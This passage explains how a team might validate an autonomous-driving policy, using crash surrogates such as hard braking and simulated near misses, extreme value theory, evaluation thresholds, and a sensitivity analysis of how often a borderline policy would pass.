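Li and colleagues compared hard braking with police-reported crashes on about 165,000 road segments in California and Virginia. Segments with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, even after the researchers adjusted for road type, ramps and lanes. But the coefficient for Virginia is more than ten times the one for California. If the model uses natural logarithms, twice as much hard braking is associated with 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. The braking data covered one recent month and the crash data about ten years. The study compares roads rather than drivers, so it doesn't show that drivers who brake hard less often than others on the same road crash less often.

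Extreme value theory offers a way to predict crashes without crash data. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, tried it on five junctions in Leeds, England. They simulated an hour of traffic five times at each junction, using a network trained on human driving, and recorded the shortest time to collision in each encounter. They then fitted a curve to the most dangerous encounters and extended it to zero seconds, which means a crash. The probability that a dangerous encounter ends in a crash is

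(1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where u is the time to collision below which an encounter counts as dangerous, σ describes how spread out the dangerous values are, and ξ describes how quickly the curve falls off.

The predicted crash frequencies fell within the 95% interval of the real ones at all five junctions when the researchers fitted each run separately and averaged the results, but at only three when they pooled the runs. The intervals were wide because each junction had few crashes in three years. At the quietest one, the interval ran from 0.01 to 1.86 crashes a year. The same method gave no useful prediction at any junction when simulated drivers followed simple rules.

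The result also depends heavily on ξ. With values close to those for one junction (u = 0.8 seconds, σ = 0.21 and ξ = −0.15), about one dangerous encounter in 280 ends in a crash. Changing ξ to −0.25 lowers that to about one in 190,000. The fitted ξ at that junction ranged from −0.26 to −0.14 between runs, but the other values also changed, which offsets some of the difference.

*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) similarly concludes that near-miss measures in general are reliable for ranking risks but not for measuring absolute risk. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) is more positive. It rated the severity of 2,000 near-crashes from a large American study of everyday driving and found them useful for modeling moderate and severe events, but it calls for more work on the most extreme crashes. For this team, near misses are good enough to halt a rollout or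 compare two candidates, but they can't replace the injury-crash limit, and they provide even less support for a claim about deaths.

### The complete set

All values in the table are illustrative. On the road, the team also watches for failures that its metrics don't cover, such as passing a stopped school bus or moving after hitting a person.

| Metric | Threshold | Action if missed | Assumption it rests on |
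|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes in a sealed evaluation | None in 15.9 million simulated miles | Reject the candidate and count the attempt | The simulator misses at most two crashes in three, and its mix of situations matches the road |
| Number of sealed evaluations | Ten | End the campaign and redesign | The team records every attempt |
| Average speed | 90% of human speed in each traffic band | Reject the candidate | Human data come from the same streets |
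| Hard braking | At most 2 per 100 miles | Reject the candidate unless review shows the braking was necessary | People and policy face the same definition |
| Near misses in simulation | At most 40 per 100,000 miles | Reject the candidate | The measures suit each kind of conflict |
| Scenario groups | None worse in two fresh batches | Return to training | The 20 groups cover the design domain |
| Gain from training | A clear fall in collisions over five cycles | End training | The development miles still resemble the road |
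| Injury crashes on the road | None in 1 million miles, at most one in 4.74 million | Halt the rollout | The software stays the same |
| Near misses on the road | Fewer than 60 in the first 100,000 miles | Halt and check the simulator | Road sensors measure them accurately |
| Stops of over two minutes on the road | At most 125 per million miles | Halt expansion | The fleet logs every stop |
| A new kind of dangerous failure on the road | None | Keep all cars out of such situations until repaired | Every car shares the fault |

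### Changing one assumption at a time

The team looks for the weakest part of the plan by calculating how often a policy exactly at the road limit would pass at least one of ten sealed evaluations if one assumption were wrong.

| What is different | Chance of passing at least one of ten |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| The team runs 20 evaluations and reports ten | 10% (one of 20) |
| The software changes halfway through one evaluation | 11% |
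| Busy nightlife streets are 3% of driving, not 1% | 24% |
| The simulator misses nine crashes in ten, not two in three | 90% |

In the software row, the old version never crashes, so only half of that evaluation's miles test the new version. The team therefore requires another sealed evaluation and restarts the road count after any change to the policy, even if the policy had already passed. In an emergency, the team can still close a street or lower the top speed without changing the policy.

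The nightlife row assumes that half of the policy's injury crashes happen on those streets. If the simulator left them out entirely, the chance would rise to 49%. But the team would notice this error quickly if it ran the first stage throughout the design domain, because in 100,000 miles the cars would drive about 3,000 miles on nightlife streets instead of the expected 1,000.

The simulator's error does the most harm and is the hardest to notice. If the factor is 10, even a policy at twice the road limit passes at least one of the ten evaluations 35% of the time. The second road stage would then stop it 86% of the time, but only after someone had been hurt. A sealed distance of 53 million simulated miles would bring the 35% back down to 5%, but the team would have to know it needed that distance.

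A factor of 10 is plausible. When Liu, Prato and Markkula counted simulated crashes directly, they got either zero or far too many. At one junction, the simulation produced more than 47,000 crashes a year, compared with 2.67 in reality. Those crashes were between simulated human drivers, so they don't give a factor for a tested policy, but the mismatch is a reason to distrust simulated crash counts.

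A much safer candidate would stay under the limit even with such an error. If it had one injury crash per 50 million simulated miles and the road rate were 10 times higher, the road rate would be 0.2 per million miles, still well below the limit. The team should therefore submit only candidates whose crash rates in development are far below the limit. Before running more sealed miles, it should rebuild more real crashes in the simulator to find out how many the simulator misses.
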